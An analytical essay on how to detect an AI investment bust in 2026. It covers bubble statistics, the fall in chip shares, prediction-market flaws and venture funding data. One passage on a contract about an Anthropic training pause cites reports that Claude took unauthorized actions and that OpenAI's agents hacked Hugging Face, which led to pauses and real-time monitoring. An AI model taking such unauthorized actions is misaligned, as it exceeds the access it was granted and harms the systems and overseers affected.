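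They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash. For comparison, an American industry had a 14% chance of a crash in an ordinary two-year period. The 2017 draft of *Bubbles for Fama* also has results for other run-up sizes and for industries outside the United States:

| Minimum two-year run-up | US run-ups | US crashes | US booms | Average US return over the next two years, relative to the market | Crashes in other countries |
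|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3% | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1% | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% | 67% |

The chance of a crash rises sharply with the size of the run-up, but average returns after a run-up of 100% are no worse than the market's. In the two years after such a run-up, the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the 19 others gained 46%, so the losses and gains nearly cancel out. Fama is therefore right that an investor could not have made money by betting against every industry that had doubled. Returns look worse after run-ups of 125% or more, but there are too few of these to rule out chance.

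Timing is also a problem for investors who correctly expect a crash. On average, prices in the industries that crashed rose another 30% after the run-up first qualified, and peaked six months after that date. Software shares qualified in March 1999 and gained another 59% over the next 11 months. Healthcare shares qualified in April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three years.

The chip index rose 107% between the end of 2025 and 22 June 2026, so it almost certainly had a run-up of the kind Greenwood and colleagues studied. Based on the run-ups in their sample, the chance of a crash within two years was at least a half. It may have been higher, since they found that crashes were more common when prices had accelerated towards the end of the run-up, and the chip index doubled in under six months. Other warning signs were rising volatility, heavy sales of new shares and unusually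 strong gains by younger companies. These rates are less reliable than they would be with 40 independent episodes, because many of the 40 in the sample overlap. Four are from the boom of the late 1920s and at least three from the dot-com bubble.

### A statistical test for explosive prices

Greenwood and colleagues chose their 100% cut-off by judgement. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013) presents a more formal test, designed as an early warning for central banks. It checks whether prices are pulling away from dividends at an accelerating rate, as they should in any bubble. In a bubble, buyers pay more for a share than its future dividends justify because they expect to sell it for even more. That extra part of the price has to keep growing at roughly the rate of return investors could earn elsewhere, or they would have no reason to hold the share. As it compounds,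 it makes up more of the price, and the price rises ever faster relative to dividends.

1. Take a stretch of the price history, called a window, and fit the equation Δy_t = α + βy_{t−1} + Σψ_iΔy_{t−i} + ε_t. Here y is the price divided by dividends, or the logarithm of the price, and Δy is its change since the previous period. The terms with ψ (psi) allow for short-run momentum, α is a constant and ε is noise.
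2. Look at β. If it is zero, y follows a random walk, and its level is no help in predicting its next move. If β is negative, y tends to return to normal. If β is positive, y is explosive. With β at 0.02, for example, and ignoring the other terms, a share priced at 50 times its dividends would tend to gain 1 point on that ratio in the next month, and a share at 100 times would gain 2.
3. Divide β by its standard error to measure the strength of the evidence.
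4. Repeat this for every window above a minimum length, with every possible start and end date, and keep the largest result.
5. Do the same with thousands of simulated random walks. If the real result is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, conclude that the price was explosive at some point.
6. To date the episode, take each end date in turn and keep the largest result over all start dates. The episode begins when this number rises above the level expected from random walks and ends when it drops back below.

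The simulations in step 5 are essential because, with so many windows, a few will look explosive by luck.

Phillips and colleagues applied the test to the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010. It picked out the boom before the 1929 crash, the post-war boom of 1954, the months before the crash of October 1987 and the dot-com bubble. An older version, in which every window had to start at the beginning of the data, found only two episodes. The newer version also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974. People remember both for falling prices, so a positive result doesn't always mean shares are too expensive.

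The results for AI shares conflict. In *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom* (2025), Basele, Phillips and Shi found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the Nasdaq market and in all of the largest American technology companies (the "Magnificent Seven") except Apple. In a follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), they concluded that the exuberance was concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia, and warned that index funds might be less diversified than their owners assume.

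Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, argue that the test can mistake a real technological advance for a bubble. They simulated markets without speculation, in which a new technology raised dividend growth for some years before its effect faded. Prices accelerated as investors anticipated the higher dividends, and the test indicated a bubble in 93% to 100% of the simulations. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* notes the same weakness, but considers the test useful because it dates exuberance by a fixed rule instead of by hindsight.

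To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the Nasdaq's level could be explained by productivity, investment in information technology and patents, and tested only the remainder. They found no explosive episode between 2020 and 2025. They also found none with the unadjusted test, which contradicts Basele and colleagues. The choice of windows may partly explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' shortest window was about 50 months, and the rally that began in late 2022 had lasted only about 38 months when their data ended, so every window that covered it also included at least a year of ordinary prices.

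The adjusted test gives little reassurance about AI. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if a bubble encourages companies to buy more computers and file more patents, the adjustment will treat part of the bubble as justified. Their method also only just detected the dot-com bubble. The result was significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level, and disappeared when they estimated the adjustment on some other periods. Signals remained for Tesla and Apple in the AI period. The data end in December 2025, so they miss the half-year in which chip shares doubled.

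In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) were concerned that the older test might register larger daily price swings as acceleration. The older test flagged 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies over 2022 to 2026. Their version, designed to handle changing volatility, flagged six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. Their cut-off would flag a random walk about one time in ten, so luck might explain one of the six but hardly all of them. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq index.

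Sarkar and Wells judged that the episodes in TSMC, Alphabet and Micron began in September and October 2025 and were still under way when their data ended. They dated Nvidia's episode from November 2023 to September 2024, but Nvidia did not go bust when it ended. By March 2026 Nvidia was the most valuable of the 12 companies, at about $4.5 trillion. The end of an episode in this kind of test may mean only that a price has stopped accelerating.

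The tests support the view that some AI shares behaved like bubbles, but they help little with the more important question of whether the whole market did. They also cannot predict when prices will fall or by how much.

### The fall in chip shares in 2026

The chip index ended 2025 at 7,083.13 and reached its record less than six months later. On the way up, it had one of its four worst days of the year on 5 June, but it was at a record again within three weeks. It then lost 20.6% in July and recovered part of the loss by the end of September. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the falls of October and November were the first consecutive monthly losses of more than 10% since 2008.

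| Date in 2026 | Close | Drawdown | Latest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,634.72 | 0% | Record close |
| 30 September | 12,628.62 | 13.7% | Partial recovery after July |
| 30 October | 10,688.80 | 27.0% | Down 15.4% in the month |
| 13 November | 10,146.32 | 30.7% | Partial recovery after a 12.3% fall on 5 November |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | 42.5% | Down 10.7% on the day |
| 23 November | 9,588.05 | 34.5% | Up 14.0% on the day |
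| 24 November | 8,832.50 | 39.6% | Down 7.9% on the day |
| 30 November | 9,438.71 | 35.5% | Up 2.7% on the day |
| 3 December | 10,002.29 | 31.7% | Up 3.9% on the day |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | 36.0% | Down 6.4% on the day |

On 20 November, the drawdown passed 40%, the level Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash, but it was back below that level the next trading day. Their data are monthly, and the drawdown at the end of November was 35.5%, so the index had a crash in daily data but not in monthly data. Anyone setting an alarm level for drawdowns therefore has to specify how often to take the price.

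It must also state which price. At the low point of the sell-off on 5 November, the S&P 500 was only 6% below its record. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip stocks' hidden bear market* (2026) lists much larger falls for chip companies, compiled by the market commentator Charlie Bilello:

| Company or index | Below its record at the 5 November low |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6% |
| Nasdaq 100 | 15% |
| Nvidia | 26% |
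| TSMC | 28% |
| AMD | 39% |
| Broadcom | 41% |
| Micron | 48% |
| Applied Materials | 57% |
| Intel | 64% |
| Sandisk | 66% |

The S&P 500 would have been a poor guide to an AI bust at that point, because most of its companies do not depend on AI spending. Nvidia's share price would also have understated the fall. It had dropped the least of the chip companies on the list, perhaps because Nvidia's customers were still placing orders while investors worried about its suppliers and weaker rivals. Micron, for which Sarkar and Wells had found especially strong evidence of a bubble, had lost nearly half its value, but several other chip companies had lost more.

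The ranking soon changed, and over the whole of November Nvidia lost 25.5% and Broadcom only 0.6%. This difference affects any index that gives large companies more weight. SMH and SOXX are both popular funds that track American-listed chip shares, but in early December Nvidia made up about 17% of SMH and 6% of SOXX. SMH lost less than SOXX in October and more in November. A broad index is probably a safer indicator of an AI bust than a single company or a fund dominated by one, since a single company's shares can fall for reasons that have little to do with AI.

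### Jensen Huang's departure and return

Nvidia's shares, for example, fell 13% at the start of trading on 12 November, the day its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, before recovering some of the loss, according to CNA's *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason in its regulatory filing, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang's Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026), but the resignation followed media reports of extramarital affairs. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that one was reportedly with a woman whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset.

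On the company's earnings call the following week, the chair said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Nvidia's and other AI shares then fell sharply. On 23 November the board reinstated Huang. According to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), the board said it had consulted senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia was up about 34% by midday, and the chip index closed 14% higher.

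This episode doesn't explain the whole November fall, because part of it came before Huang resigned. The drawdown was already 27.0% at the end of October. The 12.3% fall on 5 November came a week before the resignation, when investors were worried about tighter rules for data centres after the midterm elections. On 13 November, the day after Huang left, the index still closed above 10,000. Between 13 and 20 November, the drawdown widened from 30.7% to 42.5%, and the episode could explain much of that. But on 4 December, with Huang back in charge, the drawdown was still 36.0%.

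*Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index lost 64% of its gain the day after the rally. Analog Devices fell 17% that day despite record results, after forecasting a lower profit margin. Ehsan found only two other cases since 1994 in which the index rose by at least 10% and then fell by at least 7% the next day. One was in the pandemic crash of March 2020, and the other was in April 2025, when President Trump paused most of the new American tariffs. Neither began with news about AI, so a very large move in chip shares is weak evidence that investors have changed their minds about the technology.

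Huang's departure did have some bearing on the risk of a bust, however. Nolan reports that some investors feared Nvidia would support the rest of the industry less without Huang. Nvidia invests in other AI companies, so a change in its leadership could affect their funding. On that view, the market was responding to a real weakness in the AI boom, its dependence on one company and one executive. The surge on 23 November fits this explanation because it spread well beyond Nvidia, with the S&P 500 up about 5% at midday.

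The fall on 4 December had a more obvious connection to a bust. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target. AI companies need revenue to pay for data centres, which are the main source of demand for advanced chips. But Nvidia also announced that day that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

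A drawdown can count as part of an investment bust even if its cause is unknown, because the companies have lost value either way. The cause does affect what happens next. Shares that fall because a chief executive resigns can recover in a day when a successor is appointed, but companies may have to cut their spending for years if shares fall because customers are not paying enough for AI.

### Falls caused by AI's success

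Shares can also fall because investors expect AI to work well enough to hurt a company's business, as software shares did in early 2026. Software companies usually charge customers for each employee who uses their product. AI could reduce that income by letting customers employ fewer people or write their own programs. By the time of the Kent Clark Center's poll, software shares had fallen by a third from their peak. This suggested that investors expected AI to replace software products and perhaps the workers who used them, whereas a fall of that size in chip shares would suggest an investment bust.

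Software shares fell in those months while chip shares rose, with the chip index up 42% between the end of 2025 and 23 April 2026. An index of all technology shares would have combined the two groups and could have shown little movement. Comparing the groups is more useful than looking at either alone. If software shares fall while chip shares rise, investors probably expect AI to succeed at the expense of existing firms. A fall in both could be due to disappointment with AI, but it could equally be due to higher interest rates or fear of a recession.

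Some companies, such as Microsoft, sell software that AI might replace and also spend heavily on data centres. Their shares could fall because AI is capable enough to replace their software or because it is not capable enough to repay the investment, and the drawdown would look the same in either case. An indicator of an AI bust should therefore leave out such companies or give them little weight, even though they include some of the largest investors in AI.

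High prices for AI shares are ambiguous too. In a model by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen, workers buy AI shares as insurance against losing their wages. If workers do this in practice, a rise in share prices could reflect growing concern that AI will displace them.

The model also has the odd implication that AI shares can fall sharply because investors rule out an AI upheaval. Suppose investors who had seen a 1% chance of an upheaval per period decide that it will never happen. If dividends stay the same and the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares drops from about twice that of other shares to the same level, the price falls by about half. Part of the fall comes from investors giving up hope of the huge profits that the upheaval would have brought, and the rest from their no longer needing the shares as insurance against it.

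This effect is probably smaller in practice than in the model. Wealthy households own most shares and depend less on wages than others do, so the investors with the most influence on prices need this insurance least. But even a modest effect would make a drawdown harder to interpret. A real investment bust, in which AI companies lost much of their value and struggled to raise money, could happen because investors had become less worried about workers losing their jobs.

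## The case for prediction markets on AI events

Bond yields and share prices can move for reasons that have little to do with the risk an analyst is studying. A prediction-market contract can specify the exact event, so its price needs less interpretation. If a contract pays a dollar when a particular company stops training AI models by a particular date, traders can price it just by judging how likely that is, without a theory of saving or corporate profits.

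Contracts with different deadlines also give some idea of when traders expect an event. In October 2026, Kalshi, an American prediction market, had two contracts on whether the AI company Anthropic would announce an initial public offering (IPO). EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) reports that the contract with a 1 November deadline traded near zero, while the year-end contract stood at 75% on 19 October. Traders evidently expected the announcement in the last two months of the year.

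Some contracts bear directly on an investment bust. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) describes Polymarket contracts on the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's B200 chip. A collapse in rents would suggest that companies had built more data centres than their customers needed. In mid-August 2026 the B200 rented for $6.17 an hour, and traders saw a 5% chance that it would end the year below $3.50. A scandal at Nvidia can sink chip shares but would have little effect on rents.

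Prices also give a quick estimate of how much a piece of news matters. When the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the market's estimate of the chance that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* concludes that the news had little effect on the markets, though the estimate stayed seven points lower, which suggests that some traders still expected the designation to hurt the company.

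### How a one-dollar contract trades

On Polymarket, a dollar of collateral backs one "yes" share and one "no" share. If one trader bids 63 cents for "yes" and another bids 37 cents for "no", the platform takes the dollar and issues a share to each. When the event happens or the deadline passes, the owner of the correct share gets the dollar. Either trader can sell earlier at whatever price someone else will pay.

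Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* has a separate contract for each of several ranges of value. For the range from $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion, "yes" cost 68.3 cents at one point and "no" cost 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents, so the spread between the buying and selling prices was 5.6 cents. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5%, as the probability.

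Nobody could trade at the displayed 65.5 cents. A trader who believed the chance was 67% would have lost money on average by buying "yes" at 68.3 cents or "no" at 37.3 cents. With a spread this wide, the displayed figure could be off by nearly three points without giving anyone a reason to correct it.

### Prices and average beliefs

Even with no spread, a price may differ from what traders believe on average. The economist Charles Manski made this objection in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006). Manski assumed that every trader has the same budget and stakes all of it on whichever side looks too cheap. At price p, a dollar buys 1/p "yes" shares or 1/(1 − p) "no" shares. The numbers of "yes" and "no" shares must match. If F is the fraction of traders who think the probability is above p, then

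F / p = (1 − F) / (1 − p), which gives F = p

At a price of 40 cents, 40% of traders think the event is more than 40% likely and 60% think it is less likely than that, but how far their beliefs are from 40% is unknown. If the buyers of "yes" are only just above 40% and everyone else is at zero, the average belief is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the buyers of "yes" are certain and everyone else is just below 40%, the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%. The same price is consistent with any average between 16% and 64%.

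Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that few people bet everything they have on a small perceived mistake in a price. In their main model, each doubling of a trader's wealth is worth the same to the trader. Someone with wealth w who believes the probability is q chooses the number of "yes" shares, x, that maximises

q × ln(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) × ln(w − xp)

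The solution is x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)), where a negative x means buying "no". Traders bet more the further their beliefs are from the price. Because purchases of "yes" and "no" must balance, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. If rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs, the price is the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that under other plausible attitudes to risk, the price was usually within a few percentage points of the average, with larger gaps when traders disagreed widely.

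The reply works well for a busy market on an ordinary event, since most real traders limit their bets. It is weaker for a small market where one wealthy trader has strong views. Both models also assume that a dollar is equally valuable whatever happens, which is reasonable for a market on the date of a share sale but not for one on an AI upheaval that would make most people much poorer.

### Money tied up until the deadline

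A trader who sells "yes" has to leave money on the platform until the contract ends, and could have earned interest on it elsewhere. Suppose that the platform pays no interest, other safe investments pay 5% a year, and a trader is certain that the event won't happen. Selling "yes" at price p means putting up 1 − p now and getting back a dollar after T years. This is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 1.05^T < 1, or p > 1 − 1.05^(−T)

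The trader stops selling at about 4.8 cents for a one-year contract, 21.6 cents for a five-year contract, and 38.6 cents for a ten-year contract. A newspaper could therefore report a 20% chance of an AI disaster within five years when nearly every trader thought it impossible, because a few enthusiastic buyers had pushed the price up and nobody could profit by betting against them and holding the position until the contract expired.

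Less confident traders also stay out. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% would buy the five-year "yes" contract only below 7.8 cents and sell it only above 29.5 cents. Between those prices, the trader would expect to earn more from a savings account. The true range is probably narrower, since a trader can sometimes sell early at a profit if others change their minds.

Platforms can fix much of this problem by paying interest on the money they hold. Kalshi has paid it on open positions, and Polymarket has paid it on some long-dated contracts. Without interest, a contract that ends this month is much more informative than one that ends in 2031. This seriously limits markets on AI catastrophe, which many people expect to be years away if it comes at all.

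### Real money, play money and forecasts without trading

News reports often use "the odds" for figures that come from quite different systems:

| Platform | What participants can lose | What the published number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Real money, usually held as a digital currency | The price of a contract |
| Kalshi | Real money, on an exchange regulated by the US government | The price of a contract |
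| Manifold | Play money | The price of a contract |
| Metaculus | Points and reputation | A combination of users' forecasts |

Real money gives people a reason to find and correct mistakes, but it also attracts people who want to hedge, gamble or manipulate the price. Manifold lets users write their own questions, so it covers many AI risks that the larger exchanges don't list. Metaculus has no buyers or sellers, so neither the spread nor Manski's objection applies, but its users also have no financial reason to update old forecasts.

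### Evidence on accuracy

Prediction-market prices are hard to beat on average. ForecastBench is an ongoing test of human and AI forecasters, who see the current market figure before forecasting. Dominus (2026) analysed the results for the 527 forecasters it had tested by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than if they had copied the market figure. None reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. An AI system and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, came closest.

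This is good evidence for using the crowd's forecast instead of one's own guess, but weaker evidence for real-money markets on AI. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the market questions come from four public forecasting platforms and include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. One of the platforms, Metaculus, has no trading.

The largest real-money markets are not necessarily the most accurate. In *Prediction Markets?* (2025), Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 American election campaign. They found that 93% of the markets on PredictIt, a small exchange with limits on bets, beat chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges offered different mixes of questions, which may explain part of the gap.

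Prices are least reliable for unlikely events, which include most AI disasters. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in *Makers and Takers* (2025). People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate of loss, a contract priced at 5 cents pays out about 2% of the time, so an analyst who read the price as a 5% probability would put the risk at more than twice its true level. Gamblers on horse races also overbet long shots.

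### What polls of forecasters add

Surveys and forecasting panels have a longer record on AI than markets do, and they have mostly erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

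| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
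| AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. The forecasters did better on the economy, where most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds none. Although they underestimated the technology, they did not underestimate displacement, at least over this short period.

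None of these figures is a market price, so they cannot show whether traders would have done better. They do give a reason to doubt it, because trading corrects a shared mistake only if someone who knows better can bet against it. The people closest to the truth ran AI companies, and insider-trading rules restrict their trading.

A good record on short-term questions also does not show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Their short-term scores therefore give no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

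### Thin trading

A price combines the knowledge of many people only if many people trade. Armani found that contracts on the value of AI-related companies had attracted $230 million across Polymarket and Kalshi by August 2026. Contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and gross margin and on Broadcom's AI revenue had attracted only $124,000, although they relate much more closely to whether customers are paying enough to justify the spending on data centres.

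In a thin market, the displayed probability can be almost meaningless. Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, once showed a 43% chance on its page *Will Anthropic IPO by October 31, 2026?* when the contract had $298 available for trading, no trades in the previous day and a spread of 73 cents. On 19 August, with about $23,000 available, Orrery listed the same question at 74%. News could account for part of the difference, but when the market was thinner, even a large change in opinion might not have moved the price.

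The safety contracts are often small as well. Polymarket has a contract on whether the US government will remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026. It stood at 31 cents after $10,400 of trading, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Anyone with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price.

### Manipulation and inside information

Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested how long a price change caused by manipulation would last in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025). They placed random bets in 817 Manifold markets and recorded prices every hour. The effects faded but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. Traders might correct prices faster when real money is at stake, because they have more to gain, but they can win little in a thin market.

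Trading volume can also mislead. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025), Allen Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University looked for groups of Polymarket accounts that mostly traded with one another. They estimated that about a quarter of the platform's historical volume was wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or their associates to make a market look busy. Contracts that meet a minimum-volume cutoff may therefore still have very few real traders.

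People can also make money by influencing how a contract is resolved. On Polymarket, a user proposes the outcome, others can challenge it, and holders of the UMA digital token vote on serious disputes. In March 2025, a contract on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine paid out as "yes" although the countries had not signed one. Traders had staked about $7 million on the contract, and one large token holder reportedly cast around a quarter of the votes. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes "dispute hunting", in which users challenge a result on a technicality when the outcome is already clear in practice.

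Insider trading has a more complicated effect. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. It also published an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which found that 13 new accounts had bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Some of those traders may have been insiders.

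Trades by insiders are useful as a warning because they move the price before the public learns what the insiders know. An AI company's staff would probably be the first to know about a dangerous failure. But other traders may leave if they keep losing to insiders, and an employee who can profit from a safety failure has a reason to keep quiet about it or even to cause one.

A prediction market can also go offline. Polymarket halted its international platform for about an hour on 29 October 2026 after a security breach at a supplier (Huamani, 2026, *Polymarket paused international trading after a security issue involving a third-party provider*). An outage that short makes little difference to a monthly report, but it could matter to anyone relying on the price during a fast-moving AI incident.

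### The contract on an Anthropic pause

On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted that there was a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) repeated the figure and called it far too high for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore. Neither the post nor the article gave the contract's resolution criteria, trading volume or earlier prices. With three weeks left, the interest traders lost by tying up money in the contract could have distorted the price by only about 0.3 cents. The meaning of "pauses" was a much larger source of uncertainty.

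Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already paused work in some training environments that summer to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Less than two weeks before its own disclosure, Anthropic had argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

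Pauses may also have become partly automatic. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system stops the activity if staff cannot resolve a safety alert within 30 minutes, and that Anthropic said it had built a similar tool. If a brief automatic stop counted as a pause, one in October would have been quite likely. A halt to all training, however, would have been extraordinary for a company competing with OpenAI and Google.

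A price of 40 cents could come mostly from doubt about the rules. Suppose traders saw an 80% chance of some partial pause and a 5% chance of a complete one, and thought there was a 47% chance that a partial pause would count:

price = 0.47 × 0.80 + 0.53 × 0.05 ≈ $0.40

Traders with these beliefs would be almost sure that Anthropic would keep training its main models, yet someone reading the headline would think the odds were close to even. Clearer rules can remove much of this doubt. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a Manifold copy of a Metaculus question, would resolve YES only if one of the three companies announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A pause of any length would count. The price was 12% at one point and 4% at another. Those prices cover an earlier period, so the gap between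 them and 40% doesn't measure the effect of the wording.

Polymarket has written careful rules for other AI events. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Claude Fable 5 model on US government orders. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* lists the terms of a contract on the model's return. Access would count as restored even if some customers remained excluded because of their nationality, but a mistaken label on Anthropic's website would not count. The result would depend on Anthropic's official information and a consensus of credible reporting.

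Even with perfect rules, a change in the price of a pause contract would be hard to interpret. A higher price could mean that traders expected a dangerous failure, or that they expected Anthropic to be more cautious about the same dangers. In the first case the risk of catastrophe has risen, and in the second it may have fallen. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) focuses on a different risk, lower demand for chips, but it suggests that traders did not expect a pause to cause a bust within months.

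The 40% price is therefore weak evidence about AI safety, though it suggests that traders considered some kind of pause plausible. A contract on the failure itself, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, would be a better indicator of danger because its price should rise with the risk.

### Contracts on AI disruption

Job displacement, by contrast, has the advantage that governments already publish regular employment figures that could settle a contract. On 31 August 2026, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* (Webster, 2026) announced a regulated market on how AI affects people and businesses. The news publisher PYMNTS developed it with the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com.

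Contracts on job losses could give an earlier signal than job counts, because traders can react to a new AI model months before employers change their hiring. A contract on the number of employed programmers would be easy to settle, but an ordinary recession could make it pay out. A contract on programming jobs lost to AI would match the risk much better, but someone would have to decide which losses to blame on AI, because official employment figures don't record whether AI caused them.

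## The case for funding, revenue and debt figures

An investment bust begins when AI companies can no longer raise the money they need, often because their customers are paying too little. Funding and revenue figures record what investors and customers have paid, so they are better than share prices for confirming that a bust has begun.

Investors were still willing to finance AI when chip shares fell in November 2026, though not every AI company on the terms it wanted. That month Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest IPO ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). OpenAI, meanwhile, was struggling to complete a $20 billion sale of shares to private investors (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Someone looking only at chip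 shares might have concluded that investors were abandoning AI.

OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. It projects a total shortfall of about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*. If those projections are right, OpenAI will need new money well before 2030, whatever happens to share prices.

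### Funding rounds and valuations

In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to investors. The post-money valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion on top of a $900 billion valuation, for a post-money valuation of $965 billion. PitchBook (2026), a company that tracks private investment, points out that the $65 billion figure overstated the new money because investors had promised $15 billion of it earlier.

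In a down round, a company sells new shares for less than it did in the previous round. This is a clear sign of trouble but often a late one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that OpenAI has cut the amount it wants to raise and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. That is still far above the $852 billion valuation of its last round, so a count of down rounds would miss this setback.

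### AI's share of venture funding

American start-ups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. PitchBook found that AI companies took 86% of the money in 43% of the deals, and that rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of the total. *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the total had reached $515.8 billion by the end of September and AI's share had fallen to 82.7%. The difference between the two periods implies that start-ups raised about $103 billion in the third quarter, of which AI took roughly 69%. Using Crunchbase data, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that AI's worldwide share that quarter was almost two thirds.

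Funding for American start-ups outside the biggest deals grew between the first and third quarters, even though total funding fell by about 61%, a drop that could look like the start of a bust. Start-ups raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026). Five companies accounted for $195.6 billion of the first-quarter money in PitchBook's data, which leaves about $72 billion for everyone else. The five largest American rounds that Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026) lists for the third quarter add up to only about $19 billion, which leaves about $84 billion.

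The fourth quarter may look worse still, because venture figures exclude money raised on the stock market and so won't include Anthropic's $81 billion. AI's share of venture funding could drop sharply just because the largest AI fundraisers have gone public.

Huge deals can also hide weakness. PitchBook recorded $64.7 billion of loans to venture-backed companies in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. But there were only 280 loans, compared with 1,119 in 2025, and one was a $20 billion refinancing for SpaceX. An analyst who followed only the total would have seen a lending boom, while most start-ups were finding it much harder to borrow.

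### Late reports

Counting deals instead of dollars avoids that problem, but the counts are too low at first because many small companies disclose their rounds months late. Judging by its figures for AI deals, PitchBook had recorded about 7,540 deals of all kinds for the first half of 2026, but it estimated that the true number was 9,646.

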